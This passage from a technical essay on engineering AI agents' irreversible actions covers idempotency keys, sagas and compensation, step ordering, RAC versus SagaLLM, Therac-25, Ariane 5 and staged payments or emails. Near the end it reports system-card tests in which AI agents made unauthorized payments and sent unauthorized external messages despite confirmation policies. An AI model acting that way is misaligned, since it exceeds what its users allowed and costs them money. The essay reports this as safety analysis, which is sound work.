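- If the new call has the same intent, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the tool.
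- If the intent has changed, for example because the recipient is different, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

They have not built it yet, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify a call or be manipulated by an attack. For instance, it might classify a second genuine $500 payment to Bob as a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes its own system, REMIT, as the same kind of remedy. It also describes Crab, which gives a restored agent stored replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

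For invoices there is a simpler fix. The duplicate got through because the agent invented the reference, so ordinary code should derive it from something that a restore doesn't change:

```
key invented by the agent
    first attempt:    7f3a-90c2
    after restore:    c21e-4b7d      the bank pays again

key = "pay" + supplier number + invoice number
    first attempt:    pay-118-2041
    after restore:    pay-118-2041   the bank recognizes the order
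```

The record of attempted payments also has to be stored outside the checkpoint. Otherwise, restoring the checkpoint deletes the note "payment attempted, outcome unknown" that should have stopped the second payment.

### Sagas

Retrying makes sense only while the effect is still wanted. If a hotel has confirmed a room and the traveler then can't get there, the agent has to cancel the room instead. A saga organizes such cancellations. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced it in 1987 for database transactions that run so long that locking every record until the end would hold up everyone else.

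A saga consists of steps T1 to Tn, each of which commits separately. Steps T1 to Tn-1 have compensating actions C1 to Cn-1. If a step fails, the system can go backward or forward:

```
no failure:                    T1  T2  T3  T4
T3 fails, backward recovery:   T1  T2  (T3 fails)  C2  C1
T3 fails, forward recovery:    T1  T2  (T3 fails)  T3  T4
```

Backward recovery runs the compensations in reverse order, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. An agent that has booked a flight and then a taxi to meet it should cancel the taxi first. Forward recovery retries from a saved point and needs steps that are safe to repeat.

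The last step needs no compensation if the saga ends as soon as that step succeeds. With a late check it may need one, because the software may find T4's postcondition false after T4 has committed. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) includes Cn, a compensation for the last step, and a reviewer should include one too wherever that step has a usable compensation.

Backward recovery also assumes that the failed step did nothing. If T3 timed out, the software has to check whether T3 took effect before running C2. Otherwise it may cancel the flight even though the taxi company accepted the booking.

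Because a saga commits early, it lacks isolation, meaning that others can see its effects before it has finished. If an agent books a hotel's last room and cancels it ten minutes later, another traveler who saw "fully booked" in the meantime may already have gone elsewhere.

### Which step goes first

The order of the steps determines how much damage a failure can do. Steps that the system can compensate for go first, followed by the step that nobody can undo, often called the pivot. After the pivot, the plan should contain only steps that the system can retry until they succeed, because it can no longer go back.

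Suppose an agent arranges a trip by booking a hotel with a $40 cancellation fee, buying a non-refundable $300 train ticket, and emailing the traveler a confirmation. The hotel booking goes first, the ticket purchase is the pivot, and the email goes last.

| Step that fails | Recovery | What the traveler ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Nothing to compensate | No trip and no cost |
| Train ticket | Cancel the hotel | No trip and a $40 fee |
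| Confirmation email | Send it again | The trip, with a late confirmation |

If the agent bought the ticket first and the hotel turned out to be full, the traveler would have a $300 ticket and nowhere to stay. If it sent the email first, the traveler might read about a trip that never happened.

Within the first group, bookings that are free to cancel should usually come before those with a fee. Starting with whatever is most likely to fail also helps, since an early failure leaves less to compensate. If these rules conflict, the reviewer can compare the expected costs. For example, if the next step has a 10% chance of failing, a $40 cancellation fee costs $4 on average.

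The email belongs last even though it is irreversible, because sending it twice does little harm. But retrying won't help if the address is wrong, so the agent should confirm the address before buying the ticket, and the plan should include another way to reach the traveler.

A plan with two irreversible steps that can both fail permanently, such as the payment and the emails, has no safe order. The options are to replace one step with a reservation, or to accept the risk and decide in advance who will deal with a failure.

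### Why compensating is not undoing

A compensating action follows the original action but does not undo it. Bruce Lindsay (2008), in *Jim Gray at IBM*, gives the example of a fired missile, for which he writes that the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The debit corrects the inventory, but neither step undoes the harm to anyone the missile hit.

Compensation doesn't fully undo less drastic actions either. Cancelling the hotel costs $40. A refund returns the price of a purchase, but not necessarily the transfer fees, and it can't make up for a bill the customer couldn't pay while the money was gone. A customer who read the wrong delivery date may have taken a day off work, which correcting the date doesn't undo.

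The compensation can also fail. It often needs someone else's consent. Citibank, for example, had to sue lenders who kept its mistaken payment. A saga that can't complete C2 leaves the trip neither finished nor cancelled. Each compensation therefore needs its own postcondition and idempotency key, and a person to take over after a set number of attempts.

Compensating for an email usually means sending a correction, which is also irreversible. In *Atomix*'s tests, sagas allowed 400 of the 500 invalid emails to be sent, which would have required up to 400 corrections. The software should check and stage a correction as carefully as it should have checked the original.

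### An email store with an undo function

A well-designed repair can still include an apology. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents an undo function for people who run the server that stores an organization's incoming mail. An operator might, for example, misconfigure a spam filter and lose a day's messages. Restoring a backup would remove the bad filter, but also any mail that had arrived since the backup.

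Their system recovers in three stages:

1. Rewind: it restores the whole server to a point before the mistake.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the filter.
3. Replay: it repeats everything users and outside senders did after that point, now with the correct filter.

To make the replay possible, a program in front of the mail server logs each request as an intention, such as "delete this message". Replaying stored results instead would bring back the faulty filter's decisions.

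The replay can change what users have already seen. A message someone read in the morning may vanish because the corrected filter rejects it. The system compares the original output with the new one, and if a message is missing or altered, it puts a note in the user's mailbox with an explanation and an apology. It ignores differences nobody has seen, since most are improvements. If a user deleted a message because of text that has now changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

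Bounces, the notices that a message could not be delivered, need more care because a wrong setting might make the server reject valid mail. The system tells the sender at once that delivery has failed but that it will keep trying, and it delays the final bounce, typically for four hours. If the operator fixes the setting in that time, the message still arrives. After the final bounce, the system never delivers the message during a replay, because the sender may already have responded in some other way.

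An agent's software should follow the same rule. Suppose it reports that the $4,800 payment failed, and an employee pays the invoice by hand. If the software retries the payment an hour later, the supplier gets paid twice, and the idempotency key won't help because the employee's payment didn't carry it. Reporting nothing can also cause a duplicate. Sookocheff's *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* describes a travel service that crashes before it can confirm a booking, so the user may book the whole trip again. While an outcome is unknown, the agent should report "we are checking, please don't pay this yourself".

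Brown and Patterson could rewind the server because it held all the affected data. Their system doesn't recall messages already sent to other servers.

### SagaLLM and the cost of replanning

Few agent systems can reverse anything. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, examined 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found some form of rollback in 27, or about 6%. The count includes restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing effects in the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider rarer still.

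In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) propose that an agent's effects become visible only if all postconditions are true, and that the system otherwise roll back or compensate for the "recoverable" effects. In their working example, an agent analyzes data in its own workspace, where it can discard a failed attempt. A bank transfer may not be recoverable, and the definition offers no remedy if it isn't.

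SagaLLM applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. It pairs each operation with a compensation and keeps three kinds of information outside the agents' conversation:

- the data they are working on, such as the bookings
- a log of each operation's inputs, outputs, reasoning and compensation
- a graph showing which operations depend on which

When an operation fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to work out what to compensate and in what order. If a flight booking fails, it can cancel the hotel and train booked with it. Separate agents check the results, because Chang and Geng consider language models unreliable at finding their own errors.

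Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose each compensation and fill in its inputs. The model could pick the wrong tool or pass the wrong booking reference, and the risk grows as failures and retries lengthen the text it must read. SagaLLM also replans when something unexpected happens, which can trigger further compensations.

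In one test, machines broke down permanently, so the agent could not finish its scheduling task. With no limit on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM went through 10 rounds of replanning and about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, using 5 million tokens before it stopped. The published SagaLLM code had not run properly, so Perera and colleagues tested their own modified version, and their changes may have caused some of its problems.

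### How Robust Agent Compensation works

RAC takes recovery away from the agent and gives it to ordinary code, which works as follows:

1. It logs every tool call before running it and adds the result afterwards.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, it waits and retries.
3. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the job.
4. If no alternative works, RAC goes through the log in reverse and compensates each completed call.
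5. It tells the agent what it has done, and the agent continues from there.

RAC looks for a compensation in the agent's configuration and in the tools' descriptions, where a developer can record that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`. It queries a language model only if neither specifies one.

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and an agent whose instructions explained how to recover. The three hardest tests involved failures that the task description did not mention. Each method ran three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

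| Test | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC also used far fewer tokens and much less time on some tasks. In one planning task where nothing needed compensating, it used about 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds, while SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost 11 minutes. In the flight test, though, RAC used twice as many tokens as SagaLLM.

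RAC and SagaLLM had similar success rates on customer-service tasks: 97% each for an airline, 100% and 98% in retail, and 99% and 100% in telecoms. However, handing the customer to a person could also count as success. RAC fully completed 99% of the telecoms tasks, while SagaLLM fully completed only 2%.

Three runs per test are too few for firm conclusions, and the results changed with a stronger model. With GPT-5.4, the plain agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, as RAC did, and every method failed the flight test every time. The flight test is the closest of the three to a real saga, so RAC's two successes on it with the earlier, less capable model are weak evidence that it can reverse a series of bookings.

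The experiments don't settle the objection to SagaLLM either, because RAC mostly let a language model choose the compensations too. Versions with compensations set by hand did equally well on both machine tests, but the flight test results don't include such a version. The objection still seems right for actions that cost money. A developer needs a few minutes to write down which tool cancels a booking, and a wrong guess by the model could cancel somebody else's booking.

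### What RAC would do with a payment

RAC's more serious weakness with irreversible actions is that when it can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because harmless commands, such as printing a line of text, have no opposite, and stopping at each one would interfere with normal work. But an instant transfer may have no compensation either, and RAC would then treat it as having no side effects too.

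Like ToolGate, RAC could pay the supplier twice when the bank's reply gets lost. A timeout looks like a temporary error, so RAC would probably send the order again. This is safe only if the payment tool keeps the same idempotency key. If the second reply gets lost too, RAC may try another payment service. Its rollback covers completed calls, so it could miss a payment that went through but was logged as failed.

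In the published algorithm, the rollback stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails. If the hotel refuses a cancellation, RAC never tries to cancel the flight that the agent booked before it. It would be better to continue with any compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one, and then report every action that hasn't been undone.

A reviewer can avoid most of these problems by recording the recovery in each tool's contract:

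```
book_hotel
    if the outcome is unknown:   look up the booking by its key
    compensate with:             cancel_booking (booking reference)
    possible until:              18:00 on the day before arrival
    leaves behind:               a $40 fee
    if cancelling fails:         alert the travel desk

pay_invoice
    if the outcome is unknown:   look up the payment, do not try another tool
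    compensate with:             nothing automatic
    if the payment is wrong:     alert accounts, who ask the supplier for a refund

print_line
    no outside effect
```

The last two entries distinguish a tool that has nothing to compensate from one whose effects can't be compensated automatically. If a tool has no entry, the software should treat its effects as irreversible and ask a person before the first call.

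## Acting in small steps, and the case of physical actions

In a contract like the ones above, the entry for the cutting machine would list no compensating action, because no tool can join the cable again. Machines that cut, heat, pump or irradiate also lack other protections. An outbox can hold an email until someone has checked it, but a dose of radiation can't be held for checking because it exists only once the beam is on. The patient's body has no saved state to restore. A program can read its own memory exactly, but a machine depends on a sensor, which may be slow, broken or unable to register a large error.

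Simulating the action beforehand still helps, as do preconditions. The other option is to do a small part of the action and check it before continuing, so that any mistake is still small when the check finds it. This works only if the check can detect the mistake, and an accident with a radiotherapy machine shows how a check can fail.

### The overdose at Tyler

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the one on 21 March 1986 at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas. A man who had had a tumor removed from his back came for his ninth treatment. He was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) from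 the electron beam.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons.
2. The terminal displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she switched on the beam.
3. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet on its side explained the message only as a "dose input 2" error.
4. The dose display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's own measure of dose, although she had requested 202.
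5. She pressed "P" to proceed, her usual response to a pause. The beam came on again, and the machine stopped with the same message.

To the patient, the first burst felt like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second one hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggest a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times what she had ordered. He died of complications five months later.

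"Malfunction 54" was in effect a failed postcondition, and it appeared only after the patient had received the dose. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. An operator can give an underdosed patient the rest of the dose, but an overdosed patient needs a doctor. The display indicated an underdose, and in the operator's experience pauses had never caused anything worse than inconvenience, so she retried.

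The machine also made retrying easy. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, it was designed to shut down completely if the beam's intensity was far from the setting, and to require the operator to enter everything again. At Tyler it only paused, and the operator could resume by pressing one key.

AECL could not reproduce the fault, and the center put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and saw the same message. The patient died on 1 May. This time the center's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once and worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault. They found that it depended on how quickly she edited the settings.

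The display had probably been so wrong because the treatment machine's sensors were saturated, meaning that they could no longer register additional radiation. The same thing happened to Hager's own instrument, which first read about 804 rads. After he noticed the problem and adjusted it, he measured more than 4,000 rads, and AECL measured 25,000. A reviewer should therefore ask for a sensor that can measure the worst dose the machine could give, even if that is a hundred times the intended one.

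A precondition could have prevented both accidents. The machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the mode from X-rays to electrons during that time, one part of the program moved the equipment into position for electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, which need a much stronger beam. The software apparently never compared the equipment's position with the beam settings.

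An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate protective circuits checked the machine's setup before it acted and kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever new students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the settings.

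### The dispute over Ariane 5

AECL had carried over some of the Therac-25's software from older machines. Reused software also destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, and programmers argued for years about whether a written contract would have saved it.

The official inquiry, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss of the rocket to its guidance units, which measured its position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight of 4 June 1996, the software failed to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, because the number exceeded that format's maximum of 32,767. The conversion was part of a calculation that had served no purpose since liftoff. The software detected the error and, as its specification required, shut the unit down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed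 in the same way. Without guidance, the rocket veered off course and broke up.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a reuse error. The limit on the number had been safe for Ariane 4's trajectory, but nothing in the code recorded it. They proposed a precondition:

```
convert (horizontal_bias: INTEGER): INTEGER
   require   horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

They argued that the project would "probably" have avoided the crash with such contracts. Testers could have switched the check on, and reviewers would have compared every call with the stated limit. They conceded that the check would probably have been off during the flight, because the computer had little spare processing time.

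Ken Garlington, who had worked on flight control software since 1984, disagreed. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he first criticized the precondition. It accepts an integer, but the error occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. The precondition also allows any negative number, however large.

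His broader objection was that the engineers lacked the flight data they needed. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, but the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. A reviewer who read `Maximum_bias` would have had no figure to compare it with, and the check would not have failed in tests that lacked realistic values. With the right trajectory, an ordinary test of the whole system would have exposed the fault without any contract. Lions likewise concluded that engineers could have revealed the failure by feeding simulated flight signals into a guidance unit on the ground.

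Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the guidance software, agreed that clear interface requirements were valuable but found the case for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing". Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary to prevent the crash, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it. Ladkin (1998), who reviewed the exchange, classed the fault as a requirements error but still wanted programmers to state such limits where safety examiners would see them.

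Before launch, a contract would have been useful mainly for showing anyone who reused the routine that it had a limit, so that they could have asked for Ariane 5's figures. It seems fairer to say that a contract "might have avoided the crash" than that it "probably" would have, because the partners had already decided that those figures did not matter.

In flight, the same contract would have added almost nothing. A false precondition raises an exception, and an exception shut the units down. They could not restart because the software could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. Lions suggested that the units could instead have kept supplying their best estimates. When a check fails during a physical action, the response has to be safe at that moment, and switching off is safe only for some machines at some times.

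### Dividing the action

Suppose a machine delivers a total amount D in n equal parts, and the system checks each part. If the first part is wrong, the machine finishes that part and then may continue until the check stops it:

```
harm before detection  <=  about D/n + r * t

D/n = the size of one part
r   = the rate at which the machine continues
t   = the delay between the end of a part and the stop
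```

For example, suppose a pump is set to add 60 liters of cleaning fluid to a tank at half a liter per second, but somebody has connected the wrong fluid. The pump adds the fluid in 12 parts of 5 liters, and a sensor needs 4 seconds after each part to detect the error. If the pump keeps running during those 4 seconds, the tank receives at most 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 liters of the wrong fluid instead of 60.

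| Parts | Wrong fluid if the pump keeps running | Wrong fluid if the pump waits for each check | Time added by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 liters | 60 liters | 4 seconds |
| 12 | 7 liters | 5 liters | 48 seconds |
| 60 | 3 liters | 1 liter | 4 minutes |

If the pump keeps running, making the parts smaller helps less and less, because the pump always adds another 2 liters while the sensor takes its reading. The reviewer can then look for a faster sensor, a slower pump or a pause after each part. The same effect appears in the SEC's example of a broker who takes two minutes to notice a faulty trading program, where almost all of the program's 120,000 orders result from the delay.

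The bound holds only if the check detects the first bad part and the machine delivers roughly what the system ordered. The Therac-25 did not meet the second condition. Doctors had already divided the Tyler patient's treatment into sessions totaling 6,000 rads over six and a half weeks, but a single session gave him several times that total.

For a fault of this kind, r has to be the highest rate the machine can physically reach. Leveson and Turner report that a safety interlock cut off the beam after 0.3 seconds. If the patient received 16,500 rads in one such burst, the rate was 55,000 rads per second, and the beam delivered the intended 180 rads in about 3 thousandths of a second. Any check slower than that would have allowed an overdose. The doses are uncertain, but no operator could have reacted in time at anything near that rate.

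AECL later added a hardware circuit that stops the pulsed beam after one pulse if the radiation is unsafe. The circuit works independently of the software, so, as Leveson and Turner explain, it protects against software errors as well as many hardware failures.

### Starting the engines before the boosters

The parts don't have to be equal. If one part can be stopped and another cannot, the system should run the stoppable part first and check it before starting the other. At launch, the Space Shuttle's computers started and checked its three liquid-fuel main engines, which they could shut down, before igniting the two solid-fuel boosters, which nobody could turn off once they were burning. NASA's *SRB Ignition* describes the sequence.

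| Time before liftoff | What happens | Can the launch still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| During preparation | The ground crew removes a lock pin from each booster's ignition device | Yes |
| 5 minutes | The ignition devices rotate into the armed position | Yes |
| 6.6 seconds | The computers start the main engines, one just after another | Yes |
| 3 seconds | If all three engines have reached 90% thrust, the computers arm the firing circuits | Yes |
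| 0 | The boosters ignite, and explosive bolts release the Shuttle | No |

Each engine had three seconds to reach 90% of its rated thrust. If one did not, the computers shut all three down in an orderly way. Reaching that thrust in time was both the postcondition of starting the engines and a precondition of lighting the boosters. A postcondition on a recoverable step can protect a later irreversible step if the system waits for the check to pass.

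The computers stopped five launches after engine start. Helen Lewin, who leads launch support for the engines at their manufacturer, attributes the pad shutdowns mainly to faulty sensor readings (L3Harris, 2026). A false alarm on the pad delayed the launch, but a missed fault could have killed the crew, so accepting some false alarms made sense. On Ariane 5, the shutdown came when stopping was no longer safe.

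Other rockets use the same order. On 16 July 2026, SpaceX began igniting the 33 engines of its Starship rocket about three seconds before the planned liftoff. Four did not fire, and the other 29 shut down immediately, according to on-screen data described in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *SpaceX Starship launch aborted on the pad at the last moment* (2026). The rocket stayed on the pad, and Newsday (2026) reported that Elon Musk said SpaceX would replace two engines before trying again.

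The Shuttle's check covered only the engines, though. In 1986, dark smoke came from a joint in one of Challenger's boosters during the first seconds after ignition. The Presidential Commission that investigated the loss concluded that the smoke suggested hot gas was burning the joint's seals. Checking the engines could not have revealed this leak because the booster was not yet burning. A reviewer who uses one part of an action to test another can catch only the faults that show up in the first part.

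### Cutting long and trimming

A piece of cable that is too long can be trimmed, so the first cut should aim for a length that exceeds the target by more than the machine's largest likely error.

Suppose the order is for 1,200 mm, with a tolerance of 2 mm, and the feed mechanism may be off by up to 0.5%. If the machine aims directly for 1,200 mm, the piece may come out as short as 1,194 mm and be unusable. Instead:

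1. The machine aims for 1,210 mm. The piece will be between about 1,204 and 1,216 mm long.
2. A sensor measures it at 1,207 mm.
3. The machine trims 7 mm. An error of 0.5% on 7 mm is negligible.
4. The sensor measures the finished piece.

Cutting the cable long and then trimming it uses a little extra cable and requires a second cut. It also requires a sensor accurate to well within 2 mm, because any measurement error will carry over to the trim. The first cut must also be longer than the length in the order. If the agent misreads 1,200 mm as 120 mm, adding 10 mm doesn't help, and only checking the instruction against the order before cutting will save the cable.

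In many physical tasks, an error in one direction can be corrected. A worker can widen a hole that is too narrow or add more dye to a pale mixture. The reviewer only has to work out which error the company can still correct and make the first attempt err in that direction.

### A first batch and a test payment

The same approach works for irreversible actions in software. The agent can email a first batch of customers, check the result and then email the rest. If the delivery date is wrong, the company has to correct 50 messages instead of 1,200.

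The agent has to wait for the check before it takes the next step. If the mail program sends 10 messages a second in batches of 50, and the check takes 30 seconds, up to 50 + 10 × 30 = 350 wrong emails can go out. If the program pauses for the check after each batch, at most 50 can. The first batch should include an employee's address, so that somebody sees the message as a customer will.

The right batch size depends on the fault. A wrong date in the template affects everyone, so one message is enough to reveal it. But suppose only 24 of the 1,200 messages are wrong, perhaps because those customers ordered a different product. A random batch of 20 has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one of them, and a random batch of 100 has a chance of about 88%. Choosing the first 100 names in the customer list could be worse, since those customers may all have ordered the same thing.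 A better batch includes some customers from every product and region.

For the payment, the company can send the supplier $1, phone the number it already has on file to ask whether the money arrived, and send the remaining $4,799 if it did. If the account belongs to somebody else, the company loses $1. The phone number must not come from the invoice, because a fraudster who put their own account number there could also have put their own phone number there, and would confirm the payment.

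Splitting the payment also means changing its contract. The idempotency key suggested earlier combines the supplier and invoice numbers, so the bank would treat the second transfer as a repeat of the first, or reject it because the amount differs. Each part needs its own key:

```
pay-118-2041-test     $1
pay-118-2041-rest     $4,799
```

The precondition that no other payment for the invoice exists would also block the second transfer. It should allow one completed test payment and nothing else, and the postcondition should require the two transfers to total $4,800.

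A test payment checks the account but not the amount. If the agent has misread the invoice as $48,000, the $1 arrives safely and the agent then sends the remaining $47,999. After a small first payment, though, the company can still correct the amount, because it can always pay the supplier more.

### When small steps don't help

Some actions have no smaller version. An agent can't send half of an email to one person, and a company that demolishes a building with explosives can't bring down a tenth of it as a test. Knocking it down floor by floor would be a different action, with its own drawbacks. If there is no gradual alternative, the checks have to come before the action.

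Dividing an action can also leave things worse than either finishing or not starting. A surgeon who stops halfway may leave the patient in more danger than before the operation. Before deciding how to divide an action, the reviewer should ask whether the system can stop safely after each part. Stopping partway through the emails is reasonably safe, although for a while some customers will know the new date and others won't.

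A small part of an action may also succeed when the full action would fail. Fifty emails may reach every inbox, while sending 1,200 in a few minutes may trigger the receiving servers' spam filters. Increasing the batches gradually, from 50 to 200 and then to the rest, gives the agent a chance to notice such a problem before sending the rest.

The hardest case is harm that appears late. In December 1985, a woman receiving treatment on a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. Leveson and Turner report that the staff watched the reaction closely but did not recognize it as abnormal until January or February, and her treatments continued until 6 January. Tissue under the skin began to die six to eight months after the overdose. The hospital had divided the treatment into sessions and examined her between them, but the next session always took place before the harm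 was evident.

The pause between parts therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear. Ten minutes after the first batch of emails, the agent can know which addresses were rejected, but not whether customers have misunderstood the new date.

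## A worked plan: choosing the remedy for each step

As first written, the example plan has one postcondition per step and nothing else:

```
1  pay_invoice        after:  the supplier has received exactly $4,800
                              for the invoice, once
2  email_customers    after:  each of the 1,200 customers has received one
                              message with the correct delivery date
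3  cut_cable          after:  the piece measures 1,200 mm, within 2 mm
```

All three conditions are worth testing, but each test comes after an irreversible action. The reviewer has to decide what, if anything, is worth adding to each step.

### The order of the steps

No step depends on another's output, so the agent could run them in any order. The payment should still come before the emails, because the invoice is due even if the emails are never sent.

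The cut should come before both. If the plan fails after the cut, the company has a piece of cable it needs anyway, or at worst some scrap.

A failed cut can also change what the emails should say. If the reel is damaged and a new one takes a week to arrive, the delivery date is wrong. Because the cut comes before the emails, the agent learns this before it has told anyone the date. The early checks for all three steps should run before the cut, and the payment and email checks should each run again just before their own step.

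### What the payment checks are worth

The first question is whether the transfer has to be instant. If the invoice isn't due until next week, a scheduled transfer gives the company time to cancel and still pays the invoice on time. But suppose the invoice is due today.

The expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. The rates and costs in these calculations are all assumptions, which a company should replace with figures from its own records. Assume that 0.5% of payments go to the wrong account, that comparing the account number with one the supplier has confirmed by phone catches 70% of those errors, and that the company recovers the money in 30% of the cases the comparison misses.

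```
no remedy                   0.5% x $4,800    =  $24.00
with the payee check        30% x $24.00     =   $7.20
with recalls as well        70% x $7.20      =   $5.04
```

The company would ask for its money back with or without the payee check, and recalls alone would leave a loss of $16.80. The check therefore saves $11.76 per run.

The check will also stop some correct payments, for example when a supplier has changed banks. If it stops 2% of them and each takes $15 of staff time to sort out, false alarms cost $0.30 per run, and the check pays for itself on any invoice above about $120. If the delay also makes the company miss a 2% discount for prompt payment, each false alarm costs $111, and the check loses money once it stops more than about 11% of correct payments. A recall is worth attempting unless the attempt costs more than $1,440 (30% of $4,800), as a lawsuit easily could.

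The remaining $5.04 is an average. About one run in 950 loses $4,800 and the others lose nothing. A company that pays thousands of invoices can treat this as a running cost, but the average is not enough to judge a payment so large that losing it would endanger the company. A second person should approve such a payment, however low the average loss.

The calculation also covers only one kind of error. An agent that misreads $4,800 as $48,000 still pays the right supplier, so the payment passes the payee check. If this happened once in 2,000 payments, the $43,200 overpayment would add $21.60 to the expected loss per run, almost as much as all the misdirected payments together. Comparing the amount with the purchase records costs almost nothing and catches this error, so the reviewer should estimate each kind of error separately.

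### What the first batch of emails is worth

Assume that 1% of runs would send a wrong date, and that each wrong message costs $2 in phone calls and lost goodwill. A wrong mailing then costs $2,400, or $24 per run on average. Now suppose the agent sends 20 messages and waits, and that checking those 20 catches 80% of errors.

```
error found after 20 messages    1% x 80% x 20 x $2       =  $0.32
error missed                     1% x 20% x 1,200 x $2    =  $4.80
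total                                                        $5.12
```

The pause saves $18.88. The exact batch size matters little here, because a first batch of 200 that revealed 95% of errors would leave a loss of $5.00.

Somebody has to check the batch and release the rest, which might cost $5 in staff time. If that person wrongly stops 2% of good mailings at $25 each, false alarms add $0.50. That leaves a benefit of $13.38 before counting the delay, or 1.1 cents for each of the 1,180 customers still waiting. If the delay costs more than that, perhaps because some deliveries were due the same afternoon, the company should send everything at once.

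The value of the pause also depends on the checks before it. If ordinary code compares every date with the production schedule and removes nine errors in ten, the pause saves only $1.89, less than its $5.50 cost. The pause breaks even at an error rate of about 0.3%. The company should keep both the code check and the pause until it has evidence that its own rate is that low, and it would take about 1,000 mailings in a row without an error to be 95% confident of that.

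### The cable's tolerance

The cable feed may be off by up to 6 mm in either direction, and the order allows 2 mm. If every error in that range is equally likely, a third of the pieces cut directly to 1,200 mm will be good, a third too long and a third too short. At $10 a meter, a short piece wastes $12 of cable, so the average waste is $4 per cut.

Cutting the cable at 1,210 mm, then measuring and trimming it, costs 10 cents in extra cable and perhaps 50 cents in machine time. That expense is no longer worthwhile when the chance of a short piece falls below about 5%. On the same assumption, a machine has that 5% chance when its largest error is about 2.2 mm.

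The sensor has a tolerance as well. If its readings may be off by 0.3 mm, the postcondition should accept only readings between 1,198.3 and 1,201.7 mm. A piece that reads 1,198.1 mm might be 1,197.8 mm long, which is too short. If the sensor could be off by more than 2 mm, no reading would prove that a piece was good.

### How reliably agents ask

Adding "ask a person first" to every irreversible step works only if the agent asks and the person reads the request.

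Agents reliably ask for confirmation in simple tests. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that required confirmation, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 1.00 for transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for confirmations in general.

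Harder tests produce more failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which models did simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse. The models were tested with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
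|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often an ordinary payment would go wrong. But one model scored perfectly on routine confirmations, and a newer one still made unauthorized payments despite written instructions to ask. The payment tool itself should therefore block any payment that hasn't been approved.

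An agent can also ask for confirmation too often. OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a fault in its models, and every needless request takes attention away from the important ones.

### How carefully people read

The largest test of how people answer permission requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

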